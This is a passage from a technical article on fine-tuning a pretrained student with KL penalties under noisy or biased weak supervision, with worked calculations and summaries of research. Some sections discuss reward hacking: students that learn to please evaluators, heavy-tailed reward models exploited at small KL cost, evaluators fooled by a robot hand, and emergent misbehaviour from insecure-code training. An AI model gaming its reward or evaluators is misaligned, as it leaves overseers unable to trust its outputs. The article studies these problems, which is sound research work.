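It beats the pretrained weight when the bracket is below R. Expanding the square turns this condition into w² < Rw(2 − w), which gives

w < 2R/(R + 1)

Since w must be between 0 and 1, a lower limit below 0 becomes 0 and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the best value, w = R/(1 + R).

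| R | Values of w that beat both sources | Best w | Student's squared error as a share of the better source's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.8 | 80% |

At R = 1 the sources are equally good, any mixture beats both, and an even mixture halves the squared error. At R = 4 the labels are much better, and an even mixture's squared error is 25% higher than that of the labels alone. The right mixture improves on both sources for any R because numerical errors can partly cancel. On a single question with two possible answers, the student couldn't mix the answers and could only pick the more reliable source.

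We can express the same limits in terms of λ. With n labels that each measure the weight directly, V is σ²/n, R is nτ²/σ², and minimising the penalised loss gives w = n/(n + λ). Setting this equal to R/(1 + R) gives λ = σ²/τ² again. If R is above 1, the student beats both sources for any positive λ below 2n/(R − 1), which is always more than twice the best value. If R is below 1, the student beats both for any λ above n(1 − R)/2R, which is always less than half the best value. A developer who misjudges σ²/τ² by a factor of up to two in either direction can therefore still expect to beat both sources. For 100 labels and R = 4, the best λ is 25, and any positive λ below about 67 beats both sources.

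A real model has many parameters, and the labels constrain some combinations of them more than others. For each independent combination, the student's w is s/(s + λ), where s is the sum of the squared feature values that the training questions contribute to it. With λ = 16, the student puts a weight of 0.99 on the labels where s is 1,600 and 0.2 where s is 4. Where s is zero, it keeps the pretrained value. With a single λ, the student can therefore follow the labels on combinations that the training questions cover well and the base model on the rest. Its answer to a new question changes only as far as it depends on combinations that the labels cover.

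This analysis covers only label errors that average out as n grows, not mistakes the supervisor makes consistently.

### From a KL penalty to a distance in weights

Objectives A, B and C penalise changes in the student's answer probabilities, not its weights. For small changes the two are closely related:

KL ≈ ½ (θ − θ0)ᵀ F (θ − θ0)

F is the Fisher information matrix. Its entry for weights i and j is the product of the derivatives of ln p0(y|x) with respect to those weights, averaged over the questions and the base model's own answers. The approximation has no first-order term because the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the weights haven't changed.

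The simplest case is a model whose only weight is the log-odds of answer A. F is then p(1 − p), where p is the base model's probability for A, so at p = 0.9 it is 0.09. Lowering the log-odds by 0.1 gives an approximate divergence of 0.00045, compared with an exact KL(q‖p0) of 0.00047. One contradicting label at a noise rate of 0.2 lowers the log-odds by 1.39 under Bayes' rule, which gives an approximate divergence of 0.09, compared with an exact value of 0.16. The approximation is good when many labels each move the answers slightly, but poor when one label changes an answer a lot. It is the same for both directions of the KL divergence, so the choice of direction matters mostly for large changes.

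Adding β times the KL divergence to the negative log-likelihood of the labels is approximately equivalent to using a Gaussian prior whose inverse covariance is βF. Unlike a penalty on squared distance, the KL penalty is zero when two weights change in opposite directions without affecting any answer. A small change in the weights that affects many uncertain answers gets a large KL penalty, even though its squared distance is small.

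F also depends on which questions the developer uses to compute the KL term. If they are all about chemistry, the penalty protects the base model's knowledge of history only where the same weights affect both subjects. The KL term doesn't need labels, so the developer can add unlabelled history questions.

### Whether the prior should grow with the data

Training code often averages both the label loss and the KL term over the training questions. With squared loss, and a squared difference from the base model in place of the KL term, the objective is

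(1/n) Σ [(ỹᵢ − fᵢ)² + β(fᵢ − f0ᵢ)²]

where fᵢ is the student's prediction for question i and f0ᵢ is the base model's. (For Gaussian predictions with a fixed variance, the KL divergence is exactly proportional to this squared difference.) As in Objective C, the penalty acts as a pseudo-label from the base model, with weight β, on every question. Ten thousand weak labels therefore come with ten thousand pseudo-labels, and the prior grows as fast as the evidence.

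If all the questions measure one shared weight directly, the labels contribute a fraction 1/(1 + β) of the student's estimate, however many labels there are. At β = 1, half of the pretrained weight's error remains no matter how much data the developer collects. Under a fixed prior, the remaining fraction is λ/(n + λ), which keeps falling as n grows.

| Number of labels | Error remaining with a fixed prior, λ = 10 | Error remaining with an averaged penalty, β = 1 |
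|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 50% |

A developer who averages both terms has to set β to λ/n to keep the prior fixed. With λ = 10 and 10,000 labels, β is 0.001.

A constant β isn't always a mistake. It was correct in the earlier examples, where the base model had a separate belief about each question. Which scaling is right depends on whether the base model makes the same error on every question. To see how the two cases fit together, suppose that n differently worded questions ask for the same quantity, and that the student has to settle on one value for it. The base model's answers share an error with variance τ², and each also has a separate error with variance s². The average of its answers then has an error variance of τ² + s²/n, and the average of the labels has one of σ²/n. Weighting each average by the inverse of its variance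 gives

β = σ² / (nτ² + s²)

With no shared error, the right β is σ²/s² for any number of labels. With only shared error, it is σ²/(nτ²), or λ/n. When both are present, the shared error dominates once n is large enough, even if τ² is small. If σ² and s² are both 1 and τ² is 0.1, the right β is 0.91 for one label, 0.5 for ten, 0.09 for 100 and 0.001 for 10,000.

A pretrained model's errors are probably partly shared across questions, since a false belief about a drug affects every question on that drug. If so, a developer who chose β with 1,000 labels and kept it for 100,000 would give the base model too much weight. But the labels can share errors too, and then keeping β fixed as labels are added limits how much of the supervisor's bias the student learns.

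### Distance from the start in wide networks

Neural networks aren't linear in their parameters, but very wide ones behave almost as if they were. During training, their parameters stay so close to their starting values that a first-order approximation describes the network's output accurately. The linear formulas then apply, with the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, φ(x), as the description of question x. Hu and colleagues used this to work out what a penalty on the squared distance from the starting parameters does to a network trained with squared loss. If the starting outputs are close to zero, gradient descent converges to

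f(x) = k(x, X) [k(X, X) + λI]⁻¹ ỹ

a method called kernel ridge regression. (They write the penalty as λ² instead of λ.) The kernel k(x, x′) is the product φ(x)·φ(x′), and it determines how much a training step on question x moves the answer to question x′. For a pretrained starting point, the linear formulas imply the same solution with each label replaced by its difference from the base model's output, and the result added to that output.

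Suppose the correct answer to all ten chess questions is coded as +1 and the wrong answer as −1, and two of the nine labels are wrong. Each question has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.8 with every other question, and the network's outputs start at zero. Without a penalty, the network reproduces all nine labels, including the two wrong ones, and outputs 0.54 for the unlabelled question. With λ = 1, it outputs 0.56 for the seven correctly labelled questions, 0.23 for the two mislabelled ones and 0.48 for the unlabelled one, so all ten have the right sign. The penalty stops the network from memorising the wrong labels, but the unlabelled question has the right sign even without the penalty, because seven of the nine related questions are correctly labelled.

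In the same notation, the two main terms of the bound that Hu and colleagues proved on the clean-data error rate are

½ (√λ + a constant) × √(yᵀK⁻¹y / n) and (a constant) × √(ε/λ) / (1 − 2ε)

where y stands for the correct answers and K for the kernel values among the training questions. The quantity yᵀK⁻¹y is small when questions that the network treats as related have the same correct answer. The bound assumes that the total of the kernel's diagonal grows no faster than the number of examples. For the second term to vanish as data accumulates, λ has to grow, but it can grow very slowly. If √λ is n to the power 0.1, for instance, λ is 2.5 for 100 labels and 6.3 for 10,000. This lies between a fixed prior and one that grows in proportion to the data. Because the constants are unspecified, the bound can't tell a developer which λ to use for a particular dataset.

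In their experiments on telling fives from eights and aeroplanes from cars, the distance penalty gave lower test error than unregularised training and did about as well as early stopping. The parameters moved little, as the theory requires. Their main CIFAR-10 results come from another method, which gives each training example its own adjustable variable to absorb the label's error and discards these variables after training. The two methods are equivalent in wide enough networks. With squared loss, the second method reached 88.9% accuracy at 40% noise and 83.9% at 60%, compared with 85.9% and 78.7% for early stopping. But the network was probably outside the range where the theory holds, so these figures don't directly test the distance penalty. All the networks started from random parameters, so the experiments provide no evidence about pretrained beliefs.

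### Staying close to a pretrained network

In *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, Li and Zhang (2021) fine-tuned pretrained models with a limit on how far each layer's weights could move, which acts much like a distance penalty. When they fine-tuned an image network without limits, its weights stayed close to their starting values, and the lower layers moved less than the upper ones. They therefore allowed each layer to move further than the one below it. In Bayesian terms, this gives the upper layers a larger prior variance τ².

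They supported the limits with a PAC-Bayes bound, which uses the KL divergence between two distributions over weights, one centred on the pretrained network and the other on the fine-tuned one. If both are Gaussians with the same variance v in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2v. Their bound on the loss for new examples is the training loss plus a term that grows with the distances the weights move and shrinks as the number of training examples grows. It covers new examples labelled in the same way as the training set, so it doesn't by itself guarantee accuracy on clean labels.

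To test robustness, Li and Zhang took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on noisy labels to recognise 67 types of indoor scene. The table gives accuracy on clean test images. Ordinary fine-tuning used early stopping, and the method in the third column applies the same distance limit to every layer. The last column shows their full method, which varies the limit by layer, corrects a label when the network confidently predicts a different one, and gives less weight to examples the network fits poorly.

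| Label noise | Ordinary fine-tuning | Distance limit only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 65.0% | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| 40%, random | 57.5% | 62.7% | 68.1% |
| 60%, random | 44.6% | 51.2% | 57.6% |
| 80%, random | 27.1% | 30.2% | 34.1% |
| 25%, another network's predictions | 67.5% | 68.9% | 70.1% |

With random errors, the distance limit alone added 3 to 7 percentage points. It added only 1.4 points when the labels were another network's predictions, even though a quarter of them were wrong. That case is the closest to weak supervision, and the smaller gain fits the theory, because errors that depend on the image don't cancel as random ones do. The results support staying close to a pretrained network, but they don't test the formula λ = σ²/τ², because Li and Zhang treated the distance limits as hyperparameters instead of calculating them from the noise rate.

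Their tests without added label noise suggest that the value of the pretrained weights depends on the task. A penalty on squared distance from the pretrained weights raised accuracy on dog breeds from 82.9% to 89.0%, but lowered accuracy on car models from 89.3% to 89.0%. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, so the pretrained weights were probably much closer to good weights for dog breeds than for car models.

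### Where the student's advantage comes from

Theories of weak-to-strong training often use ridge regression because its errors can be calculated exactly. In these theories the weak labels are usually another fitted model's predictions, so their errors depend on that model's weights, unlike the independent noise assumed above. Moniri and Hassani used ridge regression to fit a supervisor on noisy data and then a student on fresh questions that the supervisor had labelled. If the supervisor's penalty was at or above its best value, the student could never beat the supervisor. If it was below that value and the student had more examples than weights, any positive student penalty up to some limit let the student beat the supervisor. With fewer examples than weights, the student's penalty also had to exceed a minimum, and in some cases no penalty worked.

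The student in that model has no pretrained knowledge. It gains by applying the regularisation that its supervisor should have had, and a developer could get the same benefit by tuning the supervisor properly. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how fast error falls as data grows. A student trained only on a supervisor's labels can't improve on an optimally tuned supervisor's rate. But when the supervisor's error comes mainly from fitting noise, a suitable student can always achieve a faster rate than the supervisor, and can sometimes reach the best possible rate even if the supervisor doesn't improve with more data. The student in *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) also has no pretrained knowledge, because it starts from zero weights.

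Moniri and Hassani added pretraining by weakening the student's penalty in one direction learned before fine-tuning. This changes the shape of the prior but leaves its centre at zero. The benefit grows with the square of the correlation between the learned direction and the true weights. In their simulations with an optimally tuned supervisor, students with a low correlation never beat the supervisor, while those with a high enough correlation did at some penalties. Pretraining can therefore help by identifying useful features, even when it provides no initial estimate of their weights.

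Combining a prior centred on the pretrained weights with new data may not make error fall at a faster rate than the better source alone. Shabanzadeh and colleagues studied this with the same true weights for both tasks and independent label noise. In their model, the combination gives a strictly faster rate only if the pretraining questions are much more varied than the fine-tuning questions and fewer in number, though not too few. In one case that meets these conditions, their formulas imply that error falls as n^−0.83 with the fine-tuning data alone, n^−0.80 with the pretraining data alone and n^−0.90 with both, where n is the number of fine-tuning examples. Language models usually see far more data in pretraining than in fine-tuning, so in this model one source would determine the rate and the other could at most reduce the error by a constant factor.

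How the base model was trained also affects how good a prior it is. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (2025) proves that, in linear ridge regression, the penalty that makes a model best at its original task is almost never the one that makes it the best starting point for another. When the tasks are related but imperfectly aligned, a stronger penalty in the original training helps the second task. But Shabanzadeh and colleagues find that, where the combination gives a faster rate, the best setting for the original training doesn't depend on the second task, so one pretrained model can serve many tasks.

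Outside linear models, pretraining can determine whether the student learns anything. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a nonlinear task in which a student with random starting weights learns almost nothing, even from clean labels, when the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights. A pretrained student that starts close enough to the true weights is pulled toward them, but training on weak labels is guaranteed to move it closer only while its distance from them is greater than φ/μ. Here μ measures the pull of the true task, and φ is an upper limit on the bias that the weak labels add to the average training step. The student improves at first and then stalls. Collecting more labels from the same supervisor doesn't reduce the bias, because it is a bias in the average.

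## Allowing for systematic label errors

Independent label errors cancel as labels accumulate, but a supervisor that makes the same mistake on every question of a certain kind will repeat it in further labels. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes these two problems for human judges. A procedure can overcome random noise by asking often enough, but it must also be robust to systematic error. Human biases can also produce systematic errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note in *Confirmation Bias*.

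The calculations below are derived from an invented example, not from training runs.

### A supervisor that prefers longer answers

Suppose each question shows two answers and asks which is better. The correct rule is to choose the more accurate answer, but the supervisor always chooses the longer one. The two rules disagree on 20% of questions, so a developer who measured the supervisor's noise rate would correctly find ε = 0.2.

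The student has to settle on one of the two rules. Pretraining favours accuracy over length by 20 nats (units of natural log-odds), or odds of about 485 million to 1. If the student assumes independent noise, a label is no evidence either way where the rules agree. Where they disagree, it favours length by 1.39 nats, the usual shift at this noise rate. The average over all questions is

0.2 × ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 0.28 nats per label

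At that rate, about 72 labels erase the 20-nat advantage. After 100 labels, the odds favor length by more than 2,000 to 1, and the student's accuracy on new questions has fallen from 100% to 80%.

If the supervisor had made independent errors at the same rate, four in five labels on the disputed questions would have favoured accuracy. Each label would then have added 0.17 nats on average to accuracy's lead over the length rule, or 12 nats over 72 labels. Measuring the noise rate more precisely doesn't help, because it is 0.2 whether the errors are independent or systematic. Letting the student learn the noise rate from the weak labels increases the length rule's advantage to 0.50 nats per label, because the length rule fits every label with a noise rate of zero while accuracy still needs 0.2. Accuracy's lead then lasts only 40 labels.

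Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that no hypothesis under consideration describes how the data arose. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, explain that if Bayesian inference converges at all under misspecification, it converges on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the true process, which they call the "pseudo-truth". Both hypotheses here wrongly assume random errors. The divergence is 0.22 nats per label for length and 0.50 for accuracy, so Bayesian updating favors length, which predicts the labels better but is the wrong rule for the task.

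### Counting correlated labels as fewer observations

The developer could use the formula for correlated estimates, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], to count n labels as a smaller effective number, where ρ is the correlation between the supervisor's errors on two questions. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.05, any number of labels counts as at most 20, which give 5.5 nats of evidence for length, so the truth keeps a lead of at least 14.5 nats. With ρ = 0.01, the limit is 100 effective labels, and the lead is gone after about 256 actual labels. To keep the lead for any number of labels, the developer has to assume a correlation of at least 0.014.

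The discount also applies to good labels. If the supervisor's errors were in fact independent, 20 effective labels would supply only 3.3 nats of evidence for the correct rule, too little to correct a base model that favoured the wrong rule by more than about 28 to 1.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes their nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Wrongly answering "contradiction" accounted for 51% of these errors, although it was the correct answer to only 16.5% of the items. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for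 independent votes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that three frontier models from different providers were each 91–93% accurate at choosing the better of two responses, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. For pairs of one frontier model and one open-weight model, the correlation was only 0.07. Adding a quite different supervisor may therefore provide more evidence than adding a second strong one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI systems that do safety research. Shared weights, data and training may make their outputs more correlated than people's, and combining these outputs could produce overconfident safety assessments.

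A developer with one supervisor can't reuse these correlations directly, because they describe several judges on the same item rather than one judge on many items. A single average also doesn't show where the errors are. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority's decisions become less reliable. In the length example, the errors are all on questions where the longer answer is worse. Discounting every label equally ignores this, and the evidence still favors length.

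### Raising the likelihood to a power

In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) studied how to update beliefs without a trusted probability model of the data. They choose the new beliefs that minimise w times the expected loss on the data plus the KL divergence from the prior, where w sets the weight of the data. This is Objective A with hypotheses in place of answers, the negated loss in place of the reward and w = 1/β. They also proved that, under their assumptions, the penalty must be a KL divergence for updating on two observations together to give the same result as updating on them one at a time.

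If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this update raises the likelihood to the power w, which statisticians call tempering. With w = 0.1, each label in the example adds 0.028 nats for length, and the truth's lead lasts about 720 labels instead of 72. With w = 0.01, the lead lasts about 7,200 labels, so a fixed power below 1 only delays the mistake. With two answers and symmetric noise, a power of 0.1 is exactly equivalent to assuming a noise rate of 0.465 with errors that are still independent. A KL penalty that is too weak brings the mistake sooner. At β = 0.1, w is 10, and the lead lasts about seven labels.

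Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, proposed a power that shrinks as data accumulate:

w = 1/(1 + n/α)

The n labels then count as n/(1 + n/α) labels, which never exceeds α. This is almost the same as the correlation formula with ρ = 1/α. If α is 50, the labels can supply at most 13.9 nats of evidence for length, so the truth stays ahead by at least 6.1 nats.

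Their justification assumes that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of data that the model describes correctly, so they condition on the observed data being close to the uncorrupted data instead of identical to them. In their coin-tossing example, the coin is fair but corruption makes 51% of the recorded tosses heads. Ordinary Bayesian updating eventually rejects the fair coin. The coarsened version, with α = 1,250 to allow for a shift of about two percentage points, continues to favor it however many tosses are recorded. If 56% of the recorded tosses are heads, the coarsened version also rejects the fair coin, given enough tosses.

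Choosing α requires estimating the size of the corruption, because 1/α is the expected divergence between the observed and the uncorrupted data. In the length example, the divergence between the actual labels and those expected from the accuracy rule with random errors is 0.50 nats. That gives α = 2, so a million labels would count as two. The labels would not lead the student away from the accuracy rule, but the student would learn almost nothing from the supervisor. This corruption is too large for the method, which suits small ones.

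Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method learns the power from the data by predicting each observation from the earlier ones. They tested it on regression problems in which half the data points had no noise, although the model assumed equal noise everywhere. Ordinary Bayesian inference fitted a needlessly complicated curve, while SafeBayes predicted very well, choosing a power of about 0.4 in one case with 100 points. But SafeBayes chooses a power well below 1 only if the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. In the length example, the posterior concentrates on length because length predicts the next label better than accuracy does, so SafeBayes would probably lower the power little, if at all.

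Bissiri and colleagues suggest several other ways to set w, including one based on a judgement about how much particular data should change the odds. A developer who decides that 1,000 labels matching the length rule should count for at most 10 nats would divide 10 by 277 and set w to 0.036. That judgement has to come from knowledge of the supervisor. The resulting numbers may also no longer be beliefs in the strict sense. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) argues that updates based on a general loss are best understood as a way of choosing decisions, and that they are Bayesian belief updates only when the loss is log loss.

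### Modelling the supervisor's rule

A developer who suspects that the supervisor favours longer answers can include that bias in the label-noise model. If the supervisor would choose the longer answer whichever rule is correct, each label has the same probability under both hypotheses. Labels that agree with the length rule are then not evidence for it, so the true hypothesis keeps its 20-nat lead.

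The developer can allow for systematic errors without being sure that they occur. Suppose the developer assigns 1% probability to the supervisor always choosing by length and 99% to it following the correct rule with independent errors. If every label matches the length rule, the evidence that length is the correct rule peaks at about 1.9 nats after ten labels. It then falls toward zero, because independent errors become an implausible explanation for so many matches. Even if the prior probability of the supervisor always choosing by length is one in a million, the peak is only about 7 nats.

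The next table compares the three remedies with the original assumption. The last column shows the downside of each remedy if the supervisor's errors were independent.

| Treatment of the labels | 1,000 labels that all follow length | 1,000 labels with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, ε = 0.2 | 277 nats for length | 166 nats for accuracy |
| Effective number, ρ = 0.05 | 5.4 nats for length | 3.3 nats for accuracy |
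| Fixed power, w = 0.1 | 28 nats for length | 17 nats for accuracy |
| Explicit length rule, 1% probability | 0 | 166 nats for accuracy |

Only the explicit model keeps systematic errors from displacing the correct rule without also weakening good evidence, because it can infer which kind of supervisor produced the labels. However, the developer has to anticipate the pattern in the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor prefers confident-sounding answers, the first label that favours a shorter answer rules out the hypothesis that the supervisor always picks the longer one, and the student returns to assuming independent errors. Allowing for occasional exceptions to the pattern makes the model less brittle. If the supervisor does always choose by length, the labels contain no information about which rule is correct, so the student depends entirely on its prior.

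*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies the same idea to human evaluators. In one example, a robot hand earned positive feedback when it was merely in front of a ball. The paper proposes modelling what the evaluator believes the system did, and treating the feedback as a judgment of that behaviour instead of the actual behaviour. The work is theoretical, and such a model is hard to build. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people's feedback on tasks that are too difficult for them is typically biased in unknown ways. It cites a study in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time.

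Inoculation prompting is a rough practical substitute. The developer names the flaw in the training prompt, for example by adding "choose the longer answer", and removes that instruction after training. The instruction already makes the student more likely to match the flawed labels, so fitting them requires less change to how it behaves without the instruction. In experiments reported in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the more strongly an instruction elicited the unwanted behaviour before training, the less of it tended to appear afterwards. However, the student still learns the behaviour. In a second 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, models trained on insecure code with a prompt telling them to be malicious rarely misbehaved by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour out, and "You write insecure code" also did to some degree.

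### What the feedback is evidence for

Even labels that perfectly follow one rule can support several conclusions. If a supervisor always prefers the longer answer, a student model trained on those labels might learn that longer answers are better. It might instead learn to predict this supervisor's choices, while still treating accuracy as important. Or it might learn to choose whatever pleases its evaluator. All three fit every label, but they lead to different behaviour if a new supervisor prefers short answers.

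Because the labels are equally probable under all three, training can't change their relative odds, which depend only on the prior. Suppose the base model's prior favours accuracy over length by 20 nats but over predicting the supervisor by only 5, which is plausible if its pretraining text contains many people with predictable biases. Under the same independent-noise assumption, predicting the supervisor overtakes accuracy after about 18 labels and stays 15 nats ahead of length.

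The log-probability reward in Objective A requires the developer to specify which event the student conditions on. A reward of 1 for matching the label doesn't specify the event, and preference scores are even more ambiguous. A high score for a reassuring medical answer could be evidence that the advice is good, that it sounds good, or that the rater wanted reassurance, and each interpretation leads to a different posterior.

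### Resisting the labels and keeping the prior's mistakes

Unlike a fixed prior, a KL term that grows with the data can withstand any number of systematic label errors. Suppose that on every disputed question the base model gives the more accurate answer a probability of 0.9. The student gives 0.8 to whichever answer its rule picks, and the developer trains it with Objective C, summing both terms over all questions. On each disputed question, switching from the accuracy rule to the length rule lowers the cross-entropy by 1.39 nats and raises the penalty by 1.11β. The student therefore keeps the accuracy rule whenever β is above 1.25, regardless of the number of labels.

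Suppose instead that the base model is biased and gives probability 0.9 to the longer answer on the disputed questions, while the supervisor makes independent errors 20% of the time. The labels favour accuracy by an average of 0.83 nats per disputed question, and the penalty favours length by 1.11β. The student learns the correct rule only if β is below 0.75. At β = 1.25, it keeps the base model's mistake no matter how many labels the developer collects. By contrast, about 120 labels would have overcome a fixed 20-nat prior in favour of length.

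No single β handles both situations, and they look similar from the weak labels alone. In each, the base model's preferred rule fits the labels less well than the rival rule (80% against 100% in the first case, 68% against 80% in the second). To choose β, the developer has to know whether the labels or the base model is more likely to err systematically. If both are biased toward longer answers, the labels and the penalty push toward the same mistake, and changing β can't correct it.

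### Rewards with extreme errors

The errors so far are numerous but individually small. A learned reward model, which scores texts instead of choosing between fixed answers, can also give a few texts enormously inflated scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as an output's true value plus an error and study whether a KL penalty limits the damage from such errors. They find that this depends largely on whether the reward has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

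They proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, a student can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. A student that raises the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% gains at least about 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead targets rewards above a million, a probability of 1 in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. Because the student behaves like the base model almost all the time, its outputs may be no more useful on average than the base model's, despite their high measured reward. With a normally distributed reward, raising the average by 10 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

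Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats for a reward gain of less than 0.03, which is inefficient. They could not search every possible text, and they warn that future reward models may have heavier tails.

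A hard label with a known noise rate avoids the heavy-tail problem because its log-likelihood is bounded. At ε = 0.2, one label can change the odds between two answers by a factor of at most 4. The effect of a soft label is unbounded, so if an overconfident supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of one in a billion, that one label subtracts more than 20 nats from the answer's unnormalized log-probability. Setting a minimum for the supervisor's probabilities prevents this.

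Bounding each label's contribution doesn't bound their sum, though, and in the length example no label contributes more than 1.39 nats. Light tails aren't enough for reward models either. Kwa and colleagues proved that as the penalty weakens, the true value of the student's outputs can grow without limit if the value has no upper limit, both value and error are light-tailed, and the two are independent. They also give a counterexample without independence, in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but varies only for outputs of middling quality. Selecting ever higher scores then selects middling outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores, and the average true value falls back to that of the base model. The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, but other researchers saw true performance decline under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think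 this kind of dependence explains the decline.

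## Estimating the noise rate and choosing the penalty

The formulas for β take the noise rate ε as known. In practice a developer has to estimate it, usually from many weak labels and a few clean ones, which cost more because someone has to check each answer carefully. The derivations so far suggest this procedure:

1. Calibrate the base model on some of the clean labels.
2. Estimate ε by comparing weak labels with clean ones.
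3. Compute a starting β from the formula for the chosen objective.
4. Train students with that β and with several smaller and larger values.
5. Choose among the students on clean labels that played no part in the earlier steps.

A developer with 300 clean labels could use 100 for the first two steps, 100 to choose a student and 100 to measure the chosen student's accuracy. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, but no known experiment tests the whole procedure.

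### Calibrating the base model

The usual method is temperature scaling, which *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes as scaling a model's logits by a single temperature, T, fitted on a validation set. With two answers, this divides the log-odds by T. If a model gives its preferred answers a probability of 0.95 but is right on only 70% of them, its log-odds should be 0.85 instead of 2.94, so T is 3.5. The developer then uses the rescaled probabilities as p0. (As *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out, people more often set a language model's temperature by hand, to vary the text it generates.)

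A single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident on some questions and calibrated on others. Here, T = 3.5 would also lower a calibrated confidence of 0.60 to 0.53. A separate temperature for each subject avoids this, but each must be fitted on clean labels from that subject.

Adjusting β can partly make up for not adjusting the temperature. In Objective A with a 0-or-1 reward, the student's log-odds for the labelled answer are logit p0 + 1/β, whereas the correct value with a rescaled prior is (logit p0)/T + L. With an uncalibrated prior, setting β = 1/(TL) gives T times the correct value, which has the same sign and so leads to the same answers. A developer who skips calibration may therefore still find a good β in the sweep, but the student's log-odds will be T times too large.

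When answers are sentences instead of single letters, the developer can estimate p0 as Nakkiran and colleagues do. They sample several responses to each question, have another language model reduce each one to a short answer, and use the share of samples that give each answer as its probability. This method can miss rare answers. An answer with a probability of 0.01 is missing from 20 samples 82% of the time, and if the developer recorded its probability as zero, no label could raise it.

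### Counting errors on clean labels

Suppose 20 of 100 weak labels disagree with the clean ones. The estimate of ε is 0.20, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 0.04. Within one standard error, ε runs from 0.16 to 0.24, and β for Objective A runs from about 0.60 to 0.87. Within two standard errors, β runs from about 0.50 to 1.06.

| Observed ε | Clean labels | Standard error of ε | β for Objective A, one standard error either side |
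|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.60 to 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 0.02 | 0.66 to 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 0.05 | 1.63 to 4.88 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 0.02 | 1.97 to 3.29 |

A hundred labels are plenty for choosing the penalty β when the supervisor is right 80% of the time. In the example with easy and hard questions, any β from 0.34 to 2.47 gave the same answers. If the supervisor is right only 60% of the time, a hundred labels are too few, because β rises steeply as the noise rate ε approaches one half.

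Clean labels contain mistakes too. If 5% of them are wrong, independently of the weak supervisor's errors, a supervisor with a true noise rate of 0.20 will disagree with the clean labels on 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 23% of questions. The developer would then set β to 0.83 instead of 0.72, a small error in the cautious direction.

The unchecked questions can make the estimate slightly more precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an estimator, PPI++, that starts from the average on the clean set and adjusts it by how unusual that set looks to an automatic judge. The same correction works for a noise rate, with the base model as the judge. In the example with easy and hard questions, the base model disagrees with the label on 33.5% of all questions. If it happens to disagree on 38% of the 100 checked ones, the sample probably contains more wrong labels than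 usual. The best adjustment factor in this example is about 0.4, so the estimate becomes

0.20 + 0.4 × (0.335 − 0.38) ≈ 0.18

This lowers the standard error from 0.040 to 0.035, as 28 more clean labels would. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can more than halve the number of clean labels needed when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. The correction doesn't assume that the base model and the supervisor make independent mistakes, because the clean labels still determine the level of the estimate.

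### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With a calibrated base model, it's tempting to do without clean labels altogether. The base model's average confidence gives its accuracy, A, and the developer can count how often its preferred answer matches the weak label. Call this agreement rate G and the unknown label accuracy a. With two answers and conditional independence, the two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong:

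G = Aa + (1 − A)(1 − a)

Solving for a gives

a = (G − (1 − A)) / (2A − 1)

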